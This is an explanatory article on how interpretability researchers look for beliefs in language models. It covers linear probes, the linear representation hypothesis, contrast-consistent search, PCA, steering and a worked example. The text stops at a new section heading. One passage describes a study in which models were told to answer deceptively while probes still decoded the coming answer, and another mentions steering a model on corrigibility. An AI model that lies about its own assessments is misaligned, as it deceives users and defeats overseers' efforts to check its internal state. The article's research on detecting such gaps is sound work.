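# How language models represent specific beliefs: linear directions, nonlinear codes and distributed storage

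## What counts as a belief inside a language model

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and outputs a probability for each piece of text that could come next. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain such networks from their internal workings, have been looking in them for something like beliefs, meaning states that mark a claim as true or false and help determine what the network writes. Researchers commonly start by comparing the network's internal numbers on true statements with those on false ones, and a simple pattern often separates the two.

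Researchers disagree about what that pattern represents. It may separately reflect each of the model's *idea-level beliefs*, which are particular propositions the model takes to be true, such as that Paris is in France. Or it may reflect a general signal that a statement or an answer is right, whatever the subject. Distinguishing these possibilities requires some vocabulary for both the network's machinery and belief.

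### From a sentence to activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The sentence "The city of Paris is in France." might become eight tokens, one for each of the seven words and one for the full stop. The model looks up an initial vector (a list of numbers) for each token. At this stage, the vector for "Paris" is the same whether the text is about the French capital or the town in Texas.

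The vectors then pass through a long series of layers, each of which works in two steps (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). First, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. Then a small neural network processes the vector at each token separately. Each step adds its output to the vector already at that position, and the running total is called the residual stream. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) estimates that the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, holds more than 10,000 numbers per token.

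Information flows only forwards through the text, so the vector at "France" can contain information from "Paris", three tokens earlier, but not the other way round. The vector at "Paris" therefore can't represent whether this sentence is true. This is one reason experimenters often read the vector at a statement's last token.

All these vectors are activations, and they change with every input. The weights are the numbers that determine how text becomes activations. Training adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the error on a task (Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*), and they normally stay fixed once it ends. Chalmers relates activations and weights to an old distinction between occurrent and dispositional beliefs. Someone who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. This belief is dispositional, because it is inactive but ready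 for use, while a judgement that someone is making right now is occurrent. He suggests that a network's occurrent attitudes would be in its activations and its dispositional ones in its weights. An experimenter who finds no sign of a belief in the activations on one prompt has therefore tested only for an occurrent belief on that prompt.

The usual tool is a probe, a separate classifier that predicts a label such as true or false from the model's activations, without seeing the text. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation vector h by a fixed weight, sums the results and adds a constant b: score = w·h + b. The weights w define a direction in activation space, and the score depends on how far h extends along it.

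### Four things behind one probe score

Suppose a linear probe distinguishes true sentences about cities from false ones with 95% accuracy. At least four things could explain this accuracy: the concepts in the sentence, the proposition they form, the model's attitude to that proposition, or the answer the model is about to give.

Chalmers uses the term "conceptual interpretability" for research that finds which concepts, such as *Paris* or *France*, are active in a system. Much work with sparse autoencoders is of this kind. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a very large set. The largest one in Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, with about 100 active at a time. One feature responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model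 wrote about the bridge repeatedly. These results don't show what the model takes to be true of the bridge.

Identifying a model's beliefs requires what Chalmers calls propositional interpretability, which concerns attitudes to whole propositions. The same concepts can form different propositions. Chalmers points out that a system in which *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The attitude matters just as much. A model given the text "Suppose that Paris is in Japan" presumably has to represent that proposition, without taking it to be true, to continue sensibly. And a system that believes a war has broken out is in a very different state from one that has war as its goal.

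A language model's answer can differ from its internal state. Long and colleagues told models to judge factual statements truthfully, neutrally or deceptively, and linear probes could decode the coming "True" or "False" under all three instructions. A probe like that picks up what the model is about to output, even if the output is a lie. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues reuse this set-up in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026). *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports that, on questions about cause and effect, a linear readout recovered the answer that the evidence supported much more often than the model's own "Yes" or "No" gave it. The paper also required the readout to reverse when the causal direction in the question reversed, which rules out a readout that only tracks wording.

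In a set of plain statements about cities, the true sentences differ from the false ones in several ways at once. They pair names that often occur together in training text, they express true propositions, the model presumably accepts them, and it would answer "True" if asked about them. Any of these differences could produce the 95 per cent.

### Evidence from information and from use

Chalmers finds two kinds of principle in most philosophical theories of what makes an internal state represent one thing and not another. According to information principles, a state represents cats if it correlates with the presence of cats under the relevant conditions. According to use principles, what a state represents depends on its effects. If amplifying a state makes a system talk about cats or seek them out, that is some evidence that the state represents cats. Information principles work well for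 perception but less well for abstract matters such as addition or democracy. Use principles work better for abstract matters but often leave several interpretations open, so theorists increasingly appeal to both.

Probing gives evidence that a model's activations carry certain information, and intervening on the activations gives evidence that the model uses it. Kenneth Li and colleagues did both with a network they had trained on the board game Othello. Their probes could decode from the activations whether a black tile was on square e4. When they changed the activations to the pattern for a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile. Chalmers considers this stronger evidence than the probe result alone that the network has a state with the content "a black tile is on e4".

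### Four criteria

Herrmann and Levinstein turn these ideas into four criteria for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree, and a representation can do well on some and badly on others.

Accuracy means that the decoded verdicts should mostly be true on matters where the model ought to have true beliefs, because we ascribe beliefs partly to explain why the model performs so well. Azaria and Mitchell built probes that met this standard on their own data, which contained no negated sentences. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when the probes' training data included some negated sentences. A deeper difficulty is that experimenters can only score a probe on settled facts, where "true"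 coincides with "easy to verify online" and "believed by most Westerners".

A coherent readout gives the same score to sentences with the same meaning and opposite scores to a sentence and its negation. It also works on combined statements, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". If a readout scored "Seven is larger than two" as true and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven" as false, it would be hard to say what the model believed about the two numbers. Coherence is a practical criterion because researchers can test it without knowing the right answers. But it is too weak to pick out belief by itself, because a readout that tracked what most Westerners believe would also be fairly coherent.

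Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, so that a probe fitted on cities also reads beliefs about plants. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against it from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction separating true from false differed between affirmative and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a pragmatic requirement. A model that tracked truth differently in different domains would have beliefs in some sense, but researchers could not decode them in a domain where they did not already know the answers.

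Finally, the model has to use the representation to work out its output, in the way a belief would be used. Tiwari and colleagues show how parts of a probe can fail this test. They took a True/False probe for the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, broke the activations down into sparse-autoencoder features, and ranked the features twice, by alignment with the probe's direction and by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to them. The tops of the two lists overlapped by only about 12 per cent. Removing the shared features flipped up to 27 per cent of the answers, compared with 6 per cent for equally large sets that ranked high only for alignment with the probe and 1 per cent for random sets.

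The gap was narrower in a check on held-out statements (12.2 against 8.5 per cent), and the direction as a whole affected behaviour, so the failure was in some of its components. In one test on 800 statements, 86 answers flipped from "True" to "False" and only 4 flipped the other way. The shared features pushed the model towards a particular answer, and removing them did not make it correct more often.

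### Whether "belief" is the right word

Some philosophers and computer scientists think it is a mistake to look for beliefs in language models. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warns that words such as "knows" and "believes" make these systems seem more human than they are, and argues that a bare language model knows nothing because all it does is predict sequences. Others hold that belief requires consciousness, understanding or a mind, and that models have none of these. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) make a related argument about language in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that models cannot plausibly have those intentions.

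Herrmann and Levinstein object that Shanahan's argument infers how a system works from what it was trained to do. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans track the truth in some domains because doing so improves their fitness. Millière and Buckner call the inference the redescription fallacy and add that chatbots undergo further training for goals other than prediction. Whether any given model tracks the truth remains an empirical question.

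Chalmers sidesteps the view that belief needs a mind by defining generalised propositional attitudes, which don't require one. Even a thermostat can have them, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70. In a later talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he calls such states "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) also defends ascribing mental states to models when doing so requires only modest metaphysical assumptions. On this reading, a model believes that Paris is in France if it has a state that represents Paris as being in France and guides its output accordingly, whether or not it has any experience of believing it.

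Thin notions of belief still differ in whether they are based on a model's outputs or its internal states. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infer a single hidden variable, a degree of belief, from a model's outputs and check whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. They find that highly capable models are usefully described as having beliefs. Because their test uses only outputs, a model could pass it whatever the format of its internal states. Herrmann and Levinstein examine internal states because they think a text generator's behaviour is too limited a basis for finding stable beliefs.

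### The linear representation hypothesis

Anyone who uses a linear probe assumes that networks represent features as directions in activation space, where a feature is anything about the input that one might want to measure. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis, and Elhage and colleagues popularised it in 2022. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that had used the phrase by December 2025. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives one simple formal version, in which the activation vector is a sum of concept vectors, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ. A sum alone has no order, so "A deceives B" and "B deceives A" would have identical representations. The model therefore also needs a way to record which concept fills which role, which researchers call binding.

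*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis "is not one hypothesis but a family". The weakest version concerns decoding, and says that some linear probe can predict the feature from the activations with an error below a chosen tolerance. A stronger version says that the model also uses the direction, so that intervening on it changes the output as a change in the feature itself would. The strongest says that every feature the network uses has its own direction, but this has counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The claim that *some* features are directions is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that a counterexample is not one of those features. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, location, feature and dataset for every claim, and to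 state whether it concerns decoding or use.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch) connects measurement by probes with control by intervention in a single mathematical framework. But as Lee and colleagues note, the theory covers only the last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that a truth probe fitted to a middle layer can also be used to change what the model believes.

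Whether a belief is represented linearly also depends on which feature is meant. A model could have a direction for "this statement is true" without having one for "Paris is in France". Chalmers rules out a separate sparse-autoencoder unit for every proposition and expects that concepts must somehow combine. Limited capacity alone cannot be the reason, because *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that a layer can in principle hold exponentially more linear features than it has neurons, provided that few are active at once.

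### Distributed, nonlinear, inaccessible

If a linear probe fails to find a belief, a researcher may conclude that the belief is distributed, nonlinear or inaccessible. None of these claims implies another.

"Distributed" means spread over many components, but these can be neurons, token positions, layers, or weights that many facts share, so the term is vague on its own. A code distributed over neurons can still be linear, because a direction normally has non-zero entries for many neurons. A code can also be local and nonlinear. For example, a single neuron might take values near +1 or −1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. No single cut-off separates true from false, so a linear probe on that neuron fails, but a probe that measures the distance from zero succeeds.

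"Nonlinear" can describe either how a network encodes a feature or how someone has to decode it. Garg and colleagues call an encoding linear if the activation vector is a sum z₁a₁ + … + zₘaₘ, where zᵢ is the value of feature i and aᵢ is its representation vector. A linear probe bᵢ then returns the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) over all features j, so every other active feature distorts the result unless bᵢ is nearly perpendicular to its vector. With k of m features active, on the order of k·log(m/k) neurons are enough if any decoding method is allowed, but linear decoding needs at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k) because it has to keep this interference small. A layer whose size falls between the two can therefore encode features linearly even though linear probes cannot recover all of them.

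This distinction also matters in practice, because the direction a probe uses to detect a feature can differ from the direction the network uses to represent it. Suppose a network with two neurons represents "true" as (1, 0) and "affirmative wording" as (1, 1). The probe (1, −1) detects truth without being affected by wording, because its dot product with (1, 1) is zero. Steering a model means adding a direction to its activations while it runs. Steering this network with (1, −1) raises the truth reading by 2 but also lowers the reading for affirmative wording by 1.

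"Inaccessible" is the least precise of the three words. Sometimes it means that information is present and decodable but the model does not use it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in image models that count objects. At the final layer, probes could read the count from the object tokens, but swapping those activations no longer changed the prediction. In the middle layers, swaps changed predictions even though probes recovered little about the count. In other cases, "inaccessible" means only that one method fails, as a linear probe does on the neuron above. A more powerful probe does not necessarily solve this, because a sufficiently flexible one can score well by exploiting noise in activations that do not contain the information, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns.

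A linear probe may also do poorly because researchers have not yet found the right direction, even though the code is linear. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on an Othello network to classify stones as black or white, accuracy was only 62 to 75 per cent. It rose to 99 per cent when they trained the probes to classify stones as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was.

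## How contrastive prompts produce a direction, and what averaging removes

The Othello probes improved once the researchers found better labels. Good labels are harder to find for beliefs, because nobody has an independent list of what a language model takes to be true. Researchers often avoid this problem by using contrast pairs, which are pairs of prompts meant to differ in only one way. A typical pair is a question followed by "Yes" and the same question followed by "No". If the model represents one of the answers as right, the difference between its activations on the two prompts should contain some trace of that.

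A direction made from contrast pairs usually combines dozens or hundreds of pairs, each about a different proposition. Combining them strengthens what the pairs have in common and weakens everything else, including anything specific to one proposition.

### From two prompts to one difference

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wrote out each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They ran the model on both texts and recorded the activation vector at the last token. Researchers can choose which layer to record from. Burns and colleagues used the last layer by default, though the middle layers worked better for two of their models. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, used layer 30 of the 80 layers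 in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

Let hᵢ⁺ be the vector for question i with "Yes" and hᵢ⁻ the vector for the same question with "No". Their difference is

dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻

Subtraction removes whatever both vectors contain equally, such as the information that the question is about cats. The two texts still differ in two ways: one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. Burns and colleagues were looking for the difference in truth. To remove the difference in wording, they subtracted the mean of all the "Yes" vectors from each "Yes" vector, and the mean of all the "No" vectors from each "No" vector:

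h̃ᵢ⁺ = hᵢ⁺ − μ⁺ and h̃ᵢ⁻ = hᵢ⁻ − μ⁻

This normalisation removes the part of the answer's effect that is the same for every question, but leaves any part that varies between questions, whether or not it relates to truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the wording of the template is the most prominent difference between the two prompts, and that the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge.

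### Combining the differences

The simplest way to get one direction from n differences is to average them:

m = (1/n) Σ dᵢ

Without labels, averaging the differences dᵢ gives the mean of "Yes" minus "No". An experimenter who knows the correct answers can instead average correct minus incorrect by reversing the sign of dᵢ wherever "No" is correct. These two averages can point in completely different directions.

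Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that when the same vector s is added to every negative activation, the mean difference is the s that brings the results closest to their positive partners, as measured by the average of ‖h₊ − h₋ − s‖². Because this result concerns only the average, the mean can fit individual pairs badly. If half the differences were +v and half were −v, the mean would be zero and would fit none of them.

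Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for variation instead. It finds the direction θ, of length 1, along which the normalised differences d̃ᵢ = h̃ᵢ⁺ − h̃ᵢ⁻ vary most from question to question:

θ* = the unit vector θ with the largest Var(θ·d̃ᵢ)

The sign of θ*·d̃ᵢ then sorts the questions into two groups, without any labels. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025), following Belrose and colleagues, splits this variance into parts:

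Var(θ·d̃ᵢ) = Var(θ·h̃ᵢ⁺) + Var(θ·h̃ᵢ⁻) − 2 Cov(θ·h̃ᵢ⁺, θ·h̃ᵢ⁻)

The total is large when the activations vary a lot along θ and the two members of a pair move in opposite directions along it. A truth direction would behave like this, because "Yes" is right exactly when "No" is wrong. But any other feature that takes opposite values on the two members of a pair would do the same.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the main method in Burns and colleagues' paper, uses more of the logic of truth. It trains a linear probe whose score passes through a sigmoid function σ, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1:

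p(h̃) = σ(θ·h̃ + b)

The output is supposed to be the probability that the text is true. Training minimises a loss with two parts, averaged over all the pairs. Writing pᵢ⁺ and pᵢ⁻ for the probe's outputs on the two texts, they are

consistency loss = [pᵢ⁺ − (1 − pᵢ⁻)]²

confidence loss = (min{pᵢ⁺, pᵢ⁻})²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always output 0.5 would also have zero consistency loss without distinguishing anything, so the confidence loss pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. After training, the score for "Yes" is the average of pᵢ⁺ and 1 − pᵢ⁻. The loss does not determine which end of the scale means "Yes", so for their evaluation Burns and colleagues used the assignment that gave the higher accuracy.

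Burns and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models, using ten datasets of questions and classification tasks. Averaged over five of the models (the sixth had trained on most of the datasets), CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each option came up equally often, were right 67.2 per cent of the time, and a linear probe trained with the correct labels reached 83.7 per cent. Adding a prefix of wrongly answered questions cut the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but CCS stayed at 83.8 per cent. Burns and colleagues took this as evidence that CCS can find knowledge that doesn't appear in a model's output. However, they noted that a prefix of correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so its accuracy may have dropped just because the input was unfamiliar.

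The top principal component scored 70.1 per cent, almost as high as CCS, even though PCA doesn't use the rule that the probabilities should add up to 1. Farquhar and colleagues later found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods with their accuracies would. Most of the success therefore seems to come from the contrast pairs, and little from the consistency loss.

### A worked example

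An invented example shows what happens to each part of the activations. Suppose that the activation vector for proposition i with answer a is

h(i,a) = cᵢ + a·u + a·tᵢ·v + a·wᵢ

Here a is +1 for "Yes" and −1 for "No", and tᵢ is +1 if the model takes proposition i to be true and −1 if it doesn't. The vector cᵢ holds everything about the question that doesn't depend on the answer. The answer signal u records only whether the answer was "Yes" or "No", and v marks an answer as right, whatever the question. The vector wᵢ depends on the answer to proposition i and appears only for that proposition. Let all the vectors be perpendicular to one another, and let u have length 3 and v and each wᵢ have length 1.

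For a single pair, the difference is

dᵢ = 2(u + tᵢ·v + wᵢ)

The term cᵢ is gone, but an experimenter who sees only the resulting vector can't separate u from wᵢ, because the vector could be divided into three parts in infinitely many ways. The vector is mostly answer signal. Its length is 2√(9 + 1 + 1), or about 6.6, and its cosine with u is about 0.90 (a cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Its cosine with wᵢ is only 1/√11, or about 0.30.

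Suppose there are 100 pairs, 50 for propositions that the model accepts and 50 for propositions that it rejects. In the plain mean of "Yes" minus "No", every pair contributes the same 2u, while the v terms cancel because half have a plus sign and half a minus sign. The wᵢ terms don't cancel exactly, but they are perpendicular to one another, so their sum has a length of only √100 = 10. This leaves a residue of length 2 × 10/100 = 0.2 in the mean. The plain mean is therefore 2u, of length 6, plus this small residue, which makes it almost entirely a direction for the word "Yes".

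Weighting each difference by its truth label tᵢ turns the average into correct minus incorrect. Now the u terms cancel and the v terms add up:

(1/100) Σ tᵢ·dᵢ = 2v + a residue of length 0.2

This is a good estimate of v. But each wᵢ contributes a vector of length 0.02, so the cosine between the average and any one wᵢ falls to about 0.01. The example also shows why the pairs have to be balanced. With 60 accepted propositions and 40 rejected ones, the weighted mean would be 2v + 0.4u. The leftover answer signal would have length 1.2, compared with 2 for the part that marks right answers.

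PCA on the "Yes" minus "No" differences finds v without any labels. The answer signal u is constant across pairs, so normalisation removes it. What remains varies by about 4 along v and by only 0.04 along a typical direction among the wᵢ, so the top principal component points the same way as the truth-weighted mean. But if the experimenter first reorders every pair as correct minus incorrect, v becomes the constant part that normalisation removes, and the top component is u, which now varies across pairs.

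| Vectors combined | What the result mostly contains | Cosine with any one wᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| One "Yes" minus "No" difference | u, v and wᵢ, which cannot be separated | 0.30 |
| Mean of 100 "Yes" minus "No" differences | u | 0.003 |
| Mean of 100 correct minus incorrect differences | v | 0.01 |
| Top component of "Yes" minus "No" differences | v | 0.01 |
| Top component of correct minus incorrect differences | u | 0.003 |

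This may help to explain why PCA did well for Burns and colleagues and badly for Im and Li. Im and Li used pairs of answers to multiple-choice questions, always subtracting the activations for the answer that went against a behaviour from those for the answer that showed it. They then added either the mean difference or the top principal component of the differences to the activations of Llama-7B-Chat. On corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, the model gave the intended answer 90 per cent of the time with the mean and 68 per cent with the top component. The mean did better on all seven behaviours they tested. When they plotted the corrigibility activations, the two kinds of answer differed along a direction almost perpendicular to the top component.

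Burns and colleagues also found that CCS sometimes worked well after training on a single pair, though results varied a lot between datasets. In the example, a single difference with the average answer signal removed is roughly 2(tᵢ·v + wᵢ). Its dot product with the same quantity for another proposition j is about 4·tᵢ·tⱼ, because wᵢ and wⱼ are perpendicular. The pair therefore sorts other propositions correctly using only v. A test on other questions cannot detect wᵢ, so success on such a test doesn't show that a single pair can reveal the belief it is about.

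### A direction for answers and a direction for correct answers

Real activations may be less tidy than the example, but some of its predictions can be tested. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of making a direction from 50 questions in ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions with four possible answers each. They put every question and answer into the same template, took the activations at the last token and scaled each vector to length 1.

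One direction, the standard displacement, was the average of the activations with the correct answer minus the activations with no answer. The other, the contrastive direction, was the average of the activations with the correct answer minus the mean of those with the wrong answers. The score for each option on a new question was its dot product with the direction, and the option with the highest score was the prediction. The baseline picked the option the model gave the highest probability, adjusted for length. Guessing would be right about 25 per cent of the time.

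| Model | Model's own probabilities | Correct minus no answer | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.0% | 26.1% | 44.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 35.1% | 61.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 44.4% | 27.6% | 66.5% |

The standard displacement was much worse at picking answers, even though it was much more consistent from question to question, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 27 to 60 compared with 8 to 15 for the other. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that it encodes "answer-ness", the change when any answer follows a question. In the example, u distinguishes "Yes" from "No" instead, but in both cases a large, consistent effect obscures the smaller one that the experimenter wants.

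The result also shows that the example is too simple in treating answer-ness as a fixed vector e, perpendicular to everything else. Such a vector would add the same amount to the score of all four options, and the standard displacement would still pick the right one. The standard displacement's poor accuracy suggests that real answers differ in how far they extend along e, perhaps because of their length or wording. Suppose e has length 3 and the correct answer scores 2 points more along v than each wrong answer. A wrong answer that extended 25 per cent further along e than the correct one would gain 2.25 points and be picked instead.

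One of the preprint's results, at layer 12 of Llama-3.2-1B, looks like an error. The two directions supposedly become almost identical there, with a cosine of 0.99. Choosing the option with the highest score on the contrastive direction was right 53.2 per cent of the time, and choosing the one with the lowest score was right 54.0 per cent. These add up to 107.2 per cent, which is impossible unless many options tied.

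Armstrong and colleagues also made contrastive directions from biology exam questions and from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Across five models, the directions for the three sets were mostly close to perpendicular, with no cosine above about 0.31. They infer that models represent the correctness of an answer in several independent ways. In the example, v would differ for each kind of task, and averaging over one task would keep what its questions share.

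However, some of the separation may be noise, because a badly estimated direction tends to look perpendicular to every other direction. The biology direction came from only 10 to 30 questions. On Qwen-2.5-1.5B it scored 40.3 per cent on the biology test, the same as the model's own probabilities, while the direction from the science questions scored 60.7 per cent. The TruthfulQA direction was well estimated, since it raised accuracy by at least 38 points in every model, but it could reflect how cautiously an answer is worded as well as whether it is right.

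### Why the CCS loss does not single out truth

CCS was meant to avoid this kind of ambiguity, because Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy its consistency condition. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can satisfy it by sorting the questions into any two groups, however arbitrary. Let g(i) be 1 for questions in one group and 0 for questions in the other, and consider a probe with pᵢ⁺ = g(i) and pᵢ⁻ = 1 − g(i). Its consistency loss is [g(i) − (1 − (1 − g(i)))]² = 0. Its confidence loss is (min{g(i), 1 − g(i)})², which is also 0, because one of the two numbers is always 0. The probe's final score for question i is g(i).

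So for n questions there are 2ⁿ different classifications, and each of them has a probe with a perfect loss. One of these probes might accept that cats are mammals and reject that Paris is in France, and the loss would be no worse. A second theorem covers probes that are less than perfect. It shows that anyone can take an existing probe and reverse its verdicts on any chosen set of questions without changing the loss. (For this proof, Farquhar and colleagues used a corrected confidence loss that treats outputs near 0 and near 1 alike.)

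The theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. In the worked example, linear probes can express them. Let gᵢ be +1 for any 50 of the 100 propositions and −1 for the others, and let the probe's weights be θ = k·Σ gᵢ·wᵢ, where k is a large positive number. The probe's score on proposition i with answer a is then k·a·gᵢ, so the loss is close to zero whichever 50 are chosen. On a new proposition the probe would output 0.5, because the new wᵢ is perpendicular to all the old ones. Its weight vector would also have to be ten times as long as that of a probe along v with equally strong scores, which is one reason training would tend to arrive at a shared feature such as v.

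Training doesn't always find a feature related to truth. Farquhar and colleagues made pairs of prompts from film reviews, with one prompt ending in "positive" and the other in "negative". They then added "Banana" to both prompts in a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to both prompts in the rest. Using Chinchilla's activations, CCS, PCA and a clustering method had all classified the original reviews well, but with the added words their accuracy fell to chance, 50 per cent. PCA and clustering now sorted the reviews by the added word, and so did many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights.

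This seems odd, because both members of a pair end in the same word, so subtraction should remove its effect. The activations must therefore contain something that depends on the combination of word and label. In the example's notation, this would be a term a·bᵢ·s, where bᵢ is +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". If s had length 2, the differences would have a variance of 16 along s and only 4 along v, so PCA would choose s.

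A more realistic version replaced the extra words with "Alice thinks it's positive" or "Alice thinks it's negative", again at random. The methods learned to predict Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probe may only detect whether the label at the end of the text matches the one in the sentence about Alice, rather than represent her opinion, because both would give exactly the same results.

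In another experiment, the prompt included examples in which Alice answered every question about companies wrongly because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then reproduced her wrong answers on new texts about companies, but still did well on other topics. PCA and clustering mostly gave the correct answers. An instruction-trained version of T5 showed the same effect only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

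### Checking a statement against its negation

One response is to require more consistency from the probe. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) pairs each harmful statement, such as a stereotype about women, with an opposing safe one. It follows each statement with "Yes" in one text and "No" in another, which gives four texts where CCS has two. If a probe reads a belief, agreeing with the safe statement should get about the same score as disagreeing with the harmful one.

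They trained ordinary CCS probes on these texts and calculated two measures. With p⁺ and p⁻ for the safe statement and q⁺ and q⁻ for the harmful one, they are

polar consistency = ½[(p⁺ − q⁻)² + (p⁻ − q⁺)²], with a minus sign if the probe prefers the safe statement on one suffix and the harmful one on the other

contradiction index = p⁺·q⁺ + p⁻·q⁻

Polar consistency and the contradiction index should both be close to zero. The contradiction index is necessary because a probe that always outputs 0.5 has a perfect polar consistency of 0 but a contradiction index of 0.5.

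Sadiekh and colleagues applied this to 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. In one dataset, the two statements in each pair differed by the word "not". About half of the harmful statements and half of the safe ones contained it, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting the word. Another dataset also included opposed statements that were separately worded. As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, the two measures differed by only 0.030 and 0.073 on average between the pairs that differed by "not" and the separately worded pairs, compared with 0.274 and 0.322 between the texts with "not" and those with "ttt".

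These probes evidently respond to negation as more than an extra word. The comparison covers only cases where a probe could separate safe from harmful statements with at least 62.5 per cent accuracy, which excluded about half of the layers in the larger models and most of those in the smaller ones. Because the labels are "safe" and "harmful", a probe for what is socially acceptable to say could pass every test without tracking what the model takes to be true.

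The method also doesn't solve the problem of non-uniqueness, and Sadiekh and colleagues present it as a test of probes rather than an improvement on them. For any pair, a probe can score perfectly on both measures by labelling either statement true, as long as it labels the other false. The 622 pairs contain 1,244 statements, and CCS alone allows 2¹²⁴⁴ classifications with zero loss. Requiring opposite labels within each pair still leaves 2⁶²² classifications.

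### What could preserve a single proposition

In the worked example, every proposition has its own direction wᵢ, but averaging over 100 propositions hides them all. Without the wᵢ, the truth-weighted mean would have a length of 2.00 instead of 2.01. Finding a general direction for right answers is therefore no evidence for or against the model also having something more specific, because the average would look the same whether the specific part were linear, as it is here, nonlinear, or missing.

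Farquhar and colleagues report a case in which contrastive methods missed linearly encoded information. On a task of identifying a text's topic from T5-11B activations, CCS, PCA and clustering all performed at about chance. A linear probe trained with labels solved the task from the same activations, so the information was present in linear form but not prominent enough for methods that pick out whatever varies most.

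One way to preserve wᵢ is to average over paraphrases of a single proposition instead of over different propositions. Examples are "Paris is in France", "France contains Paris" and "You can visit Paris without leaving France". If each wording adds its own perpendicular vector of length 1, averaging 25 "Yes" minus "No" differences reduces the wording's contribution to length 0.4 and leaves 2(u + tᵢ·v + wᵢ) intact. Averaging over paraphrases alone therefore doesn't separate u, v and wᵢ.

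Asking a reversed question as well would remove u. Answering "Yes" to "Is Paris in France?" affirms the same proposition as answering "No" to "Is Paris outside France?" The mean activation for those two answers minus the mean for the two opposite answers is 2(tᵢ·v + wᵢ), if the model uses the same wᵢ for both ways of affirming the proposition. The cosine between the difference and wᵢ rises from 0.30 to 0.71. Subtracting an estimate of v obtained from other propositions would then leave mostly wᵢ. Sadiekh and colleagues' four texts have the right form for this, but they used them to evaluate one probe shared by all the statements.

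The remaining vector could still reflect the topic. Nearly all the paraphrases mention Paris and France, so the vector might partly represent saying "Yes" in a text about France, whatever the claim. Controls would need to use the same concepts in other claims, such as "France is in Paris" and "Paris is the largest city in France". Translations would help separate the proposition from its wording, because they express it with mostly different tokens. The format can matter too. When Armstrong and colleagues used their direction to choose among answers that a model had written freely, accuracy fell from 36.0 to 35.3 per cent, although perfect choices would have raised it to 46.7. They attribute this to the change from short answers to full sentences. A convincing direction for one proposition would have to work on new wordings of it and not respond to related claims.

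Even then, the direction might not represent a belief. In the example, wᵢ marks the answer "Yes" to proposition i, and it would be the same if the model took the proposition to be false. A component specific to the belief would have the form a·tᵢ·zᵢ and would reverse if the model's attitude to the proposition reversed. While that attitude stays fixed, tᵢ is constant, and the experimenter can't distinguish wᵢ from tᵢ·zᵢ by adding paraphrases. The experimenter would have to change what the model takes to be true about Paris and check whether the direction reverses.

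## The linear signal of truth and how far it generalises

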